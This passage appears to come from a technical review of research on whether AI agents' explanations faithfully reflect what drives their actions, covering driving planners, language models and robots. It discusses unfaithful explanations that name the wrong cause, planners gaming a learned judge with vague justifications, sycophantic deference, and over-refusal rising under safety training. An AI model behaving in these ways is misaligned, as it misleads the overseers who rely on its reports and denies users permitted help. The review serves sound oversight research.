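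No competent driver could meet this standard literally, since manoeuvre labels are too coarse to steer by, and the actual planner still uses the image when it produces the path. In practice, the chain helps identify which pairs of stages to check.

| Check | What passes |
|---|---|
| Image and scene | The description mentions things the camera shows |
| Scene and justification | The scene supports the reasons |
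| Justification and manoeuvre | The labels suit the reasons |
| Manoeuvre and path | The path carries out the labels |
| Justification and path | The path does what the justification claims |

Comparing the justification directly with the path catches contradictions that a broad label can hide. Suppose the justification is that the car must slow for a bend, the label is "speed adapt", and the car speeds up along the path. The label fits both the justification and the path, even though they contradict each other.

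If R(u, v) is 1 when a pair fits and 0 when it does not, the consistency of a trace is the product of R over the five pairs. A single failure makes the product 0. The true values of R are unavailable during training, so the critic estimates the probability c(u, v) that each pair fits. The reward is:

−ADE + Σ log c(u, v) + format

The format term is +1 for a correctly structured output and −10 otherwise. The logarithm penalises one clear failure heavily. Four checks at 0.95 and one at 0.05 add up to −3.2, which is lower than the −2.6 for five checks at 0.6. Since ADE is in metres and all the terms have equal weight, a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 on one check reduces the reward as much as 2.9 metres of extra trajectory error.

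Foutter and colleagues trained the planner on about 100,000 scenes, with 16 outputs per scene. Unlike NVIDIA, they used no anchor to limit language drift.

### Training and validating the critic

The researchers trained the critic on 40,000 traces, split into four equal groups. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one group for recorded human drives, and the fine-tuned planner produced another. To make the third group, the researchers replaced one part of each trace, such as the scene description or the path, with the same part from another trace. For the fourth, Gemini introduced a subtle contradiction into each trace.

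Gemini then labelled the pairs in every trace as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a speed chart. Foutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open vision-language model, as a critic to reproduce these labels. On 250 held-out annotations, the critic's balanced accuracy was 0.87, where balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent cases, so guessing scores 0.5. The critic was least accurate at judging whether the scene and justification were consistent (0.78) and most accurate for the justification and manoeuvre (0.94).

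Those scores measure how well the critic imitates Gemini, so the researchers also compared Gemini with people. Four annotators labelled 100 traces, and Gemini matched the majority 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the check. These figures exclude two-two splits among the annotators, which are probably the hardest cases. If Gemini's errors were independent across the five checks, all five of its labels would match the majority on only about 56 per cent of traces. Errors probably cluster in the same traces, so the true share is probably higher, but a verdict on the whole trace is still less reliable than a verdict on one pair.

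Agreement between Gemini and people was lowest on the scene and justification. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.385 between Gemini and individual annotators and 0.526 between annotators.

The labels for this check also do not quite measure what the chain requires. Foutter and colleagues told Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. Some of the deliberate contradictions changed only the scene description so that it no longer supported the justification. Under those instructions, such a trace should fail the image-and-scene check but pass this one.

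### Results on German roads

Foutter and colleagues trained copies of the same fine-tuned planner with different rewards, then had Gemini judge the consistency of the results. Training used US roads, and the main test used about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

One alternative was a VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-4B without special training, which used NVIDIA's grading prompt to compare each output with a reference trace. A prediction reward favoured reasoning that made the planner's own path more probable. A swap reward favoured paths that were more probable after the planner's own reasoning than after reasoning for a different manoeuvre. The table below shows the percentage of traces that passed each check. It omits the justification-and-manoeuvre check, which every version passed at least 95 per cent of the time.

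| Reward | Trajectory error | All five checks | Image and scene | Scene and justification | Manoeuvre and path | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 6.117 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| Trajectory | 4.169 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Prediction | 5.546 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| Swap | 4.196 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
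| VLM judge | 4.282 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Pinocchio | 4.324 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding the trajectory alone raised overall consistency by 15.7 points, mostly because the planner got better at carrying out what it had written. Training with the VLM judge brought consistency 14.1 points higher still, and Pinocchio scored only 3.9 points above the VLM judge. On held-out US scenes, the difference between Pinocchio and the judge was 2.4 points (64.8 against 62.4 per cent). Pinocchio's trajectory error in Germany was 3.7 per cent higher than with the trajectory reward alone, which is a small increase given the gain in consistency.

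Pinocchio did best on both checks that involve the path, but the VLM judge did better on the image-scene and scene-justification checks. The critic was least accurate on those two checks, so its errors probably limited what the planner learned.

None of the alternatives used NVIDIA's rule-based consistency check, so the experiment does not show whether five learned checks work better than a simple rule. The prediction and swap rewards come closer to rewarding the path's dependence on the text, but they improved consistency little or not at all. Foutter and colleagues did not edit any of these planners' text to see whether the path would change to match, so their results do not show which reward produced the most dependence.

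### Hazards added to 66 scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations. They had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. Each model planned a path for the original image and the edited one, and Gemini compared the two outputs. The text succeeded if it correctly identified the hazard and stated a sensible response, and the path succeeded if it changed in a sensible direction. Overall success required the text and the path to fit both each other and the hazard. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

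| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| VLM judge | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Trajectory reward | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes rather than 66, probably because one response went unscored. Foutter and colleagues describe Pinocchio's result as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but Pinocchio succeeded in five scenes and Alpamayo in three. If the two models were equally good, eight successes would be split at least this unevenly about 70 per cent of the time.

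Pinocchio and Alpamayo differ more in path responses (21 against 10), but they also differ in size and training data. The better comparison is with the same planner trained on the trajectory reward, whose path responded in 16 scenes.

Pinocchio's path responded in nine more scenes than its text did, so in at least nine scenes the path changed sensibly even though the text did not clearly identify the hazard. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but we would expect them if the image can affect the path without going through the text.

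### Necessary but not sufficient

Foutter and colleagues offer a proof that, with a perfect judge, every mechanistically faithful policy passes all five checks. In such a policy, each stage comes only from the stage before it, so each neighbouring pair is consistent. The justification and the path are not neighbours, but the justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the path must still trace back to the justification. Every pair therefore passes, and the product is always 1. A policy whose traces sometimes fail is thus not mechanistically faithful.

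This argument depends on treating "comes from" as equivalent to "fits". A policy might follow its own text exactly but use "lane keeping" as a private code for turning right. Each stage would then control the next, but the manoeuvre and the path would not fit in ordinary English. In a more realistic example, Alpamayo-1.5's text mentioned speed bumps that were not there. The text controlled the car but would have failed the image-and-scene check. The proof works if consistency means only that each stage's content can be traced to an earlier one, but the critic judges whether two stages fit in their ordinary meaning. A failed check can therefore reveal a mistake in perception rather than an unfaithful explanation.

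As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, the converse is false under either meaning, because a policy can write a consistent trace but choose its path without relying on that trace. For example, suppose the agent that brakes for brake lights while writing about pedestrians uses Pinocchio's format, and both a pedestrian and brake lights are ahead.

| Check | What the judge finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
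| Image and scene | The text mentions a pedestrian, and one is visible | Pass |
| Scene and justification | A pedestrian in the road is a good reason to stop | Pass |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The labels are "yield" and "lane keeping" | Pass |
| Manoeuvre and path | The car slows to a stop in its lane | Pass |
| Justification and path | The car stops, as the justification requires | Pass |

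Yet the pedestrian had no effect on the path. Over the 1,000 scenes in that example, the agent would pass every check in 980. Failing in the other 20 would lower its reward, but training might not remove the bypass. In the ten scenes with a pedestrian and no brake lights, the agent could pass every check by leaving the pedestrian out of its text and driving on, because no check penalises omissions. Only the trajectory term would penalise driving on. If brake lights appeared in exactly the scenes that had pedestrians, the agent would pass every check in all 1,000, and neither part of the reward would discourage the bypass.

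### The limits of a learned judge

Gemini wrote the reference traces, labelled the critic's training data and scored the final tests. It also created the hazard scenes and judged the responses to them. Because Pinocchio learned to imitate Gemini's labels, a planner trained with Pinocchio has an advantage on a test that Gemini scores. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of trace, the planner could learn to produce more traces of that kind, and its measured consistency would rise.

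The comparison with human annotators does not rule this out, because it used traces from the critic's dataset, which the researchers collected before the planner trained against the critic. A better test would have people rate the final outputs without knowing which model produced them. Researchers could also assess the path by measuring the car's offset from its lane, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum did.

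The judging instructions also allow vague justifications. Gemini had to accept a justification that made no specific claim about the car's motion, and could reject a manoeuvre label only if the justification explicitly contradicted it. A planner could therefore improve its score by writing less specific justifications. The fixed list of manoeuvres limits this, but a label such as "set speed tracking" still fits many paths. Foutter and colleagues do not report whether the justifications became vaguer during training. More generally, a model trained against a learned judge may learn to write what the judge accepts, whether or not it is true.

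Both *Alpamayo-R1* and Foutter and colleagues compared their rewards in open-loop tests, where errors cannot build up and other road users cannot react. Foutter and colleagues call closed-loop simulation an important next step. Judging each moment separately can also miss conflicts between steps. Nguyen and colleagues observed that Alpamayo's reasoning sometimes switched between conflicting decisions, such as turning left and right, from one step to the next. Each plan could fit its own explanation and pass all five checks even if the car kept switching between the two turns.

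## Training the explanation to name what changed the decision

An agent that brakes because of brake lights can write that it is stopping for a pedestrian and still pass every consistency check. Erasing the pedestrian reveals the mismatch, because the agent still brakes. Engineers could use this test in training by rewarding the agent for mentioning something if and only if removing it changes the action. In the 490 scenes with both a pedestrian and brake lights, the agent would lose reward for writing "Stopping for the pedestrian" and gain reward for mentioning the brake lights.

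This signal comes from the agent's own behaviour, so nobody has to write the correct explanation in advance. The experiments below apply it to language models that answer questions or respond to requests, not to robots or vehicles.

### Mention it only if it mattered

Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. Adding the word "secretly" might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The explanation should mention "secretly" if the answer changes and leave it out otherwise. The reward is 1 when the explanation follows this rule and 0 when it doesn't.

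Some insertions were random words, and others were opinions in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model answered first and then wrote 16 explanations of that answer, which GRPO compared with one another. Because the explanation comes after the answer, this training can make the model better at disclosing what influenced its answer, but it cannot make the answer depend on the explanation.

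Phi-CCT, the measure that Cheah and colleagues used, is the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset. Suppose 100 questions give these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 24 | 6 |
| Insertion did not change the answer | 14 | 56 |

The correlation multiplies the two cells where I and M match, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

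Phi-CCT = (24 × 56 − 6 × 14) / √(30 × 70 × 38 × 62) ≈ 0.57

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mention exactly the insertions that mattered, and 0 would mean no relation.

This model earns an average reward of 0.80. But a model that never mentioned an insertion would earn 0.70, because silence is correct in the 70 cases where the insertion had no effect. Its explanations would contain no information about what influenced the answer, yet it would have little reward left to gain from training. Cheah and colleagues therefore balanced their data so that half the insertions changed the answer. A model that is always silent then earns only 0.50, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time in each row still earns 0.80.

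The table below gives Phi-CCT for new questions of the same kinds, before and after training, and for two commonsense tests that the models had not practised, after training only.

| Model and insertion | Before | After | After, on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 |
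| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 |

The training worked on familiar kinds of question. The score of 0.691 on held-out tests is impressive, but the other three scores did not hold up.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.178 on random words after training on opinions, and 0.057 on opinions after training on random words. The paper's text describes the 0.178 as transfer from random words to opinions and suggests that random words teach a more abstract rule. Its results table gives the opposite direction, which undercuts that suggestion.

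Requiring only a mention is also a lenient standard for disclosure. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase. When the word "tutorially" was added to one of the options, Llama-3.1-8B switched to the answer that Remy wants to make sure the directions are accurate. Its trained explanation was that Remy would go on without worrying about whether they were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the word, but it contradicts the answer and doesn't indicate that the word caused the switch.

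Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues took the influence labels from the model before training and did not update them. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards these old labels, rather than from better disclosure.

### Predicting an influence without stating it

Cheah and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. (These figures come from the paper's table, because the text gives several of the reinforcement learning scores where the fine-tuning scores should be.) Yet when the same models had to explain their answers, they rarely mentioned the influences they could now predict.

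The supervised models practised one-word answers, while the reinforcement learning models practised writing explanations. The difference in disclosure may therefore come from the task rather than the training method, so these results don't show that disclosure requires reinforcement learning.

*Would this change your answer?* found a similar gap on more varied material. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. This skill carried over to prompts from a different source and to planted hints,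 neither of which had been in the training data.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. A large Qwen model improved from 59 to 68 per cent at attributing its answers to a hint, but an eight-billion-parameter one did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones by confidently describing effects that did not occur. Answering a question about a named cause is evidently easier than finding the cause unprompted, as writing an explanation requires.

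### Letting an outsider make the prediction

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tested whether a model's reasoning helps someone predict its answers, instead of searching the reasoning for a particular word. They planted a cue in a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and the model wrote its reasoning and answered. A second model, the simulator, read the question, reasoning and answer, then predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counted as faithful if the prediction was right.

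When the prediction was wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrote the reasoning to state the cue's influence, making up to ten attempts. Training then made the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. This method reached a given level of faithfulness about five times faster than reinforcement learning alone. It also shows that models can learn to disclose a cue's influence largely by imitation, if they imitate explanations rather than one-word answers.

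In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a donut that her husband had been saving, and added that they thought it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user without mentioning the user's opinion in its reasoning. After training, it wrote in its reasoning that the act was inconsiderate, and then, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The model still deferred to the user, but a reader could now see this in its reasoning.

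Hase and Potts scored the simulator by the geometric mean of two rates: how often it recognised that a cue had changed the answer, and how often it recognised that a cue had not. On general-knowledge questions, training raised this score by about 35 points. On a test of logical inference, the share of influential cues that the simulator spotted rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Describing the test in the prompt also helped, but it raised Qwen3-235B's score by only 11 points, compared with 36 from training.

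The gains shrank in less predictable settings. When a variety of related questions written by another model replaced the cue test, simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not transfer to these questions, or vice versa. The score rose from 34 to 72 for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for cues against an answer, such as one marking it as incorrect.

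Another of their experiments, which put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, may explain why. The model had to describe how a cue would affect it before seeing the cue, so it ended up guessing which cue to discuss. This kind of training signal works best when the model can tell which factor the test will change.

Rewarding an explanation can also change the decision it explains. Hase and Potts gave extra weight to reasoning that corrected a simulator which would otherwise have been wrong. Without the reasoning, the simulator was usually wrong only when a cue had changed the answer, so the extra weight also favoured being influenced by cues. At the weight they chose, cues influenced large models about as often as before, but a higher weight could increase this. An agent could then earn more reward by acting on something irrelevant and reporting it honestly.

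### Changing the explanation or changing the behaviour

When an explanation and a behaviour do not match, training can change either one. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, built a method that can do both. They ask a model a general question, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, and separately give it a particular request of that kind. The model never has its general answer in view when it responds to the request. A consistency function, φ, scores how well the general answer z predicts the response y, and training maximises the average of:

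φ(z, y)

Explanation training uses this score to train only the general answers, while behaviour training uses it to train only the responses. A weight λ mixes the two, from explanation training alone at 0 to behaviour training alone at 1.

They first tested explanation training on a problem with a known answer. They taught Llama-3.1-8B to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For 50 coins, the model also learned to state the probability of heads. For 40 of the others it received only consistency training, and the last 10 were held out from that too. If the model produces h heads and t tails for a coin and states a probability p, the score is:

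φ = [h log p + t log(1 − p)] / (h + t)

The score is highest when p matches the share of heads in the model's own flips. After 70 heads and 30 tails, a p of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76.

The researchers compared stated and actual biases using R², which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 if the model does no better than stating the average bias every time, and negative if it does worse. On the held-out coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model taught the true biases of all the other coins reached 0.62. These figures are imprecise because there were only ten held-out coins, but they suggest that training a model to be consistent with its own behaviour can work about as well as giving it the right answers.

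In the second test, the model wrote rules about refusing requests. It described in two or three sentences what it would and would not do for each of ten kinds of request, such as those involving privacy or hate speech. Eight copies of one language model, each given different ethical instructions, judged whether each response followed the rule.

Pres and colleagues measured how useful the rules were with a score from Mayne and colleagues, the normalised simulatability gain. If A₀ is a predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is its accuracy with it, the gain is:

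(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, it removes half the errors, and the gain is 0.5. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

The table below also shows how often the model refused requests that it should have refused under its rule. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these requests after reading the rule. The last column is the failure rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

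| Training | Simulatability gain | Expected refusals that occurred | HarmBench failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15.0% |
| Explanation | 0.81 | 92% | A smaller drop than with the other two |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Explanation training made the rules informative. Behaviour training made the model safer, but refusals of harmless requests also rose from 1 to 10 per cent, which users would surely notice. The abstract nonetheless describes the safety gain as coming without a substantial increase in these refusals.

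Behaviour training made the rules less useful. Pres and colleagues point out that the untrained rules were vague, so training the model to follow them pushed it towards generally cautious behaviour. Predictors could anticipate that caution without a rule, and their accuracy without one rose from 73.0 to 78.5 per cent. This left the rules with less to add, but it does not explain why reading one lowered accuracy, to about 72 per cent judging by the published figures. As the researchers also suggest, the model had probably learned to follow its rules on the training requests but not on new ones.

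Behaviour training makes the model's responses agree with its rule without making them depend on it. The rule isn't in the model's context when it responds, so editing the rule would not change the response.

### Rules that fit any behaviour

When Pres and colleagues optimised consistency without safeguards, the model often gave "be safe" as its rule for every kind of request. Almost any response satisfies that rule under some interpretation of safety, so the rule scores highly but can't be used to predict refusals. A model whose stated rule is to refuse everything, and which does refuse everything, is also perfectly consistent.

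They added several safeguards. The prompt asked what specific content the model would refuse, what specific content it would provide, and the conditions for each. The categories of request did not overlap, which made it harder to reuse one rule. The judges had opposing ethical instructions, so they would disagree over a loosely worded rule, and they had to reject any rule irrelevant to the request. During behaviour training, an extra reward discouraged refusals the rule did not call for, and practice on ordinary instructions kept the model from refusing everything.

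These measures did not fully work. One user asked for a company policy that gave an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The model wrote the policy, but this did not fit its original rule for requests about AI control. After explanation training, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule for this category now prohibited instructions for hacking credit-card systems and descriptions of suicide methods. All eight judges accepted the response as consistent with the new rule, even though the rule had nothing to do with AI control.

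These narrow rules may have inflated the rise from 36 to 92 per cent. If a rule prohibits only extreme content, Gemini will tend to test it with extreme requests, which almost any safety-trained model will refuse. But this cannot explain the simulatability gain, because Gemini wrote the 400 borderline requests for that test without using the rules. A reader given a narrow rule can correctly predict that the model will comply with most of those requests. Training made the rules more accurate by making them less strict, because the original rules were stricter than the model's actual behaviour.

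The coin experiment avoided this problem by the way it scored explanations. Each stated probability divides a fixed total between heads and tails, so hedging is penalized, as the lower score for 0.5 shows. The refusal judges decided only whether a response was permitted, so a rule that permits everything receives no penalty. Pres and colleagues tried having the judges estimate how likely each response was under the rule, but the estimates varied too little to be useful. They call the loss of this predictive scoring their biggest limitation.

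The training data must also include behaviour from cases where a rule applies and cases where it doesn't. Qwen3-8B complied with most of the requests, so a vague rule scored about as well as a precise one, and the training barely improved its explanations. Training would also barely improve the explanations of a driving agent if it used only scenes where the agent never had to stop.

### Access to causes or a theory of oneself

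A model that correctly names what changed its decision may have privileged access, meaning information about its own processing that an outside observer lacks. Or it may have learned a theory of its behaviour, for instance that professors' opinions tend to sway it, and applied that theory to the case. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain themselves by applying such theories.

An accurate report is not enough to show that a model has privileged access to its own state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that correctly identified its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Further tests showed that the model's reports depended on the style of the text it had written rather than on the setting itself. Another model given the same text did equally well.

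A similar shortcut may explain some of Cheah and colleagues' results. Their inserted opinions always favoured a wrong answer, so a model that usually answers correctly by itself can guess that an opinion swayed it whenever its answer matches the opinion. Anyone who can see the question and the answer could apply the same rule. The rule doesn't work for random words, and neither model did well on the held-out tests with those.

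The standard way to test whether a model has privileged access to itself is to train a second model on the same data about the first and see which predicts the first better. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with hints added to multiple-choice questions. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained for this was right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9 per cent for an untrained Qwen3-8B. The trained Qwen also did better at predicting the effect of changing Qwen's internal activations (64.0 against 54.1 per cent).

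This advantage is real, but the trained copy of Qwen could gain it without inspecting a decision. It could answer the question without the hint and report the result, since it would usually give the same answer as the original, while Llama would often give a different one. Li and colleagues also trained only the copy and kept the original fixed, so the two were no longer identical.

*Would this change your answer?* ran the same kind of comparison on its more varied edits and found no advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B learned to predict Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict itself, and the reverse was also true.

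Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations have an advantage even without special training. They compared each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped predictors more in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of simulatability gain. But the other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not require access to the model's own processing.

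Similarity between models could explain even these advantages. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research which found that models predict similar models better, with no further advantage in predicting themselves. Li and colleagues' results partly fit this. When they trained models to describe what Llama-3.1-8B's internal features represent, the older Llama-3-8B did as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100), while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested twelve models on nine benchmarks and found that their descriptions of their own behaviour were generic, and that more capable models did no better.

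A better experiment would base a model's decisions on factors that nobody could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses one in which researchers trained models to make choices using random preferences, then asked them in a separate conversation how much each factor mattered. The models' reports were informative, and ordinary models could not guess the preferences, so common sense cannot explain the result. But training might also have stored a fact about the models' preferences, and the models could be recalling that fact rather than monitoring their decisions.

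Changing the behaviour after the explanation training would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an agent has learned to report that it brakes for brake lights, and engineers then train only its driving until it brakes for pedestrians instead. If its reports change to match without further explanation training, they must draw on something connected to the current policy. If they still mention brake lights, the agent was repeating an outdated theory. The engineers would also need, as a control, a closely related model trained on the same record of the agent's behaviour.

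For supervision, a learned theory of the agent's behaviour may be good enough in familiar situations, and an outside model could learn it just as well. The difference between such a theory and a report of the actual cause matters more when something unusual drives the decision. A theory built from common causes will tend to give a common cause, so the explanation will sound normal when the supervisor most needs to know that something is wrong.

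### From answers to actions

The basic procedure also applies to an agent that acts. Manalu and colleagues erased objects from driving scenes and compared the resulting paths. The same comparison could be used to reward an agent for mentioning an object if and only if erasing it changes the path. None of the papers in this section trained a robot or a vehicle this way. The closest material is in *Would this change your answer?*, where about 9 per cent of the prompts in the main source were transcripts of agents at work.

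A path rarely flips in the way a multiple-choice answer does, so engineers would have to decide how large a change counts as influence. If D is the distance between the original path a and the path a′ after the edit, one option is:

I = 1 if D(a, a′) > d, and 0 otherwise

The threshold d must exceed the variation between repeated runs on the same scene, or the reward will teach the agent to attribute random differences to whatever was erased. Random variation also limits how predictable any agent can be. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a predictor with perfect knowledge of Qwen3-32B's most likely answers would reach a simulatability gain of only 77.8 per cent, because the model sometimes answers differently when asked again.

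Balancing the data would be harder for a driving agent. If erasing an object changes the car's path in only 5 per cent of scenes, an agent that never mentions an object is right 95 per cent of the time. Engineers would need to collect or construct many more scenes in which the object matters.

Testing one factor at a time could also train the agent to leave out the reasons for its action. When a car waits at a red light behind a stopped car, an if-and-only-if reward would penalise any mention of the light or the stopped car, because the car would still wait if either one alone were removed. The highest-scoring explanation would leave out both, unless the tests also removed the two together.

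Hase and Potts's results suggest that the greatest difficulty may be covering enough possible causes in training. Their method did well when the test changed a conspicuous cue, but a road scene has many possible causes for a decision, and the agent cannot tell which one a researcher will remove. Training would need to vary pedestrians, lights, road layout and the car's own recent motion. Hase and Potts did not find transfer between cues and general questions, which is a reason to doubt that training on some of these would be enough for the rest.

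Engineers would also have to keep the reward from changing how the car drives. If the explanation and the action share parameters, rewarding disclosure could make the car respond to more things, which would give the explanation more to disclose. Freezing the part of the model that chooses the path would prevent this and keep the influence labels up to date. The explanation would then have to describe the existing policy, including any bad habits the policy had learned.

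## Enforcing the stated plan while the agent runs

Engineers can also leave a trained model unchanged and control which actions the robot or car carries out. They can sample several actions from the model and execute one that fits its stated plan, or they can discard the model's action and have a separate controller carry out the manoeuvre the text describes.

### Picking the attempt that fits the plan

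Wu and colleagues took the sampling approach in SEAL, a method for robots. Their model failed mostly in carrying out its text plans rather than in writing them, so they used the plan as the standard for choosing actions. The model alternates between moving and writing text that lists the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next one, such as picking up a can of soup.

After the model writes a new subgoal, SEAL goes through three stages, called hypothesise, predict and verify. The model randomly samples ten action sequences for that subgoal, and each runs in its own copy of a simulator. The first two stages overlap because the model needs the simulated camera image to choose its next movements. A sequence ends when the model switches back to writing. OpenAI's GPT-4o then receives the subgoal, an image from the start of the task and images from the end of the sequence, and judges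 whether the robot achieved the subgoal. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

The LIBERO recordings come with only one instruction per task, so Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each video into steps and write a sentence for every step, then checked the results by hand. They made three training sets: ten long tasks, those ten plus extra tasks about putting things in a basket, and all of LIBERO-100.

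They then ran each task 50 times in familiar and altered conditions. The table shows success rates after training on the largest set. π0 is a robot model that writes no text, and V-GPS chooses among π0's actions using a learned estimate of future reward. The "unchecked plans" model writes plans like SEAL's model does, but executes its first attempt. The figures are averages of the published per-task results, and some differ from the printed averages by up to two points.

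| Test | π0 | V-GPS | Unchecked plans | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects swapped or added | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 28% | 23% | 25% | 46% |
| New combinations of learned skills | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

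Wu and colleagues report an 8 per cent gain on familiar tasks, but the per-task results show 8 points only for the middle training set and 6 for the other two. The largest gain on new combinations was 15 points, from 38 to 53 per cent. This gain is over the same model without the check, although the abstract describes it as a gain over prior work. The earlier selection method, V-GPS, scored 16 per cent. With the smallest training set, SEAL did slightly worse on new combinations than the unchecked model (16 against 18 per cent), though that test had only two tasks.

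The benefit also varied greatly between tasks. Checking raised success from 30 to 82 per cent when the robot had to put cream cheese and tomato sauce in the basket, but only from 2 to 4 per cent when the items were milk and tomato sauce. Selection can't help if none of the ten attempts is good.

### The odds with an imperfect verifier

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.4, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. A perfect verifier would identify a successful attempt whenever there was one.

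A verifier that makes mistakes lowers this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a good attempt and f the chance that it accepts a bad one, the probability of executing a good attempt after N tries is:

S = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ], where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it. A verifier that accepts 90 per cent of good attempts and 20 per cent of bad ones gives a = 0.36 and s = 0.48. Five attempts then succeed with probability 0.72 instead of 0.92. More attempts barely help, because S cannot exceed a / s, which is 0.75.

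The same verifier does worse on harder subgoals, where more of the attempts it checks are bad. If p is 0.1, the probability of success is 0.26 with five attempts and approaches 0.33 as the number of attempts grows.

Attempts are also rarely independent. In Iyengar's example, a language model solves mathematics problems 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96 per cent of the time, but the real figure was 61 per cent because the model almost never solved some of the problems. In the milk task, with a 2 per cent success rate, ten independent attempts at the whole task would include a success 18 per cent of the time, and choosing at every subgoal should do at least as well. SEAL's 4 per cent therefore suggests that most attempts failed for the same reason, or that the verifier rejected the good ones.

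Wrongly accepting an action may also do more harm than taking none. An earlier analysis of repeated sampling, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), found that if accepting a bad answer does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero. A kitchen robot can usually stop and ask for help, but a car in moving traffic can't always do so.

### Predicting the outcome on a real robot

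Wu and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, and the robot acted in the same simulator that predicted each outcome. Once GPT-4o accepted a sequence, they set all ten simulators to the state that sequence had reached. The predictions were therefore exact, but a robot in a real kitchen could not count on that. Wu and colleagues suggest using a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of the scene instead.

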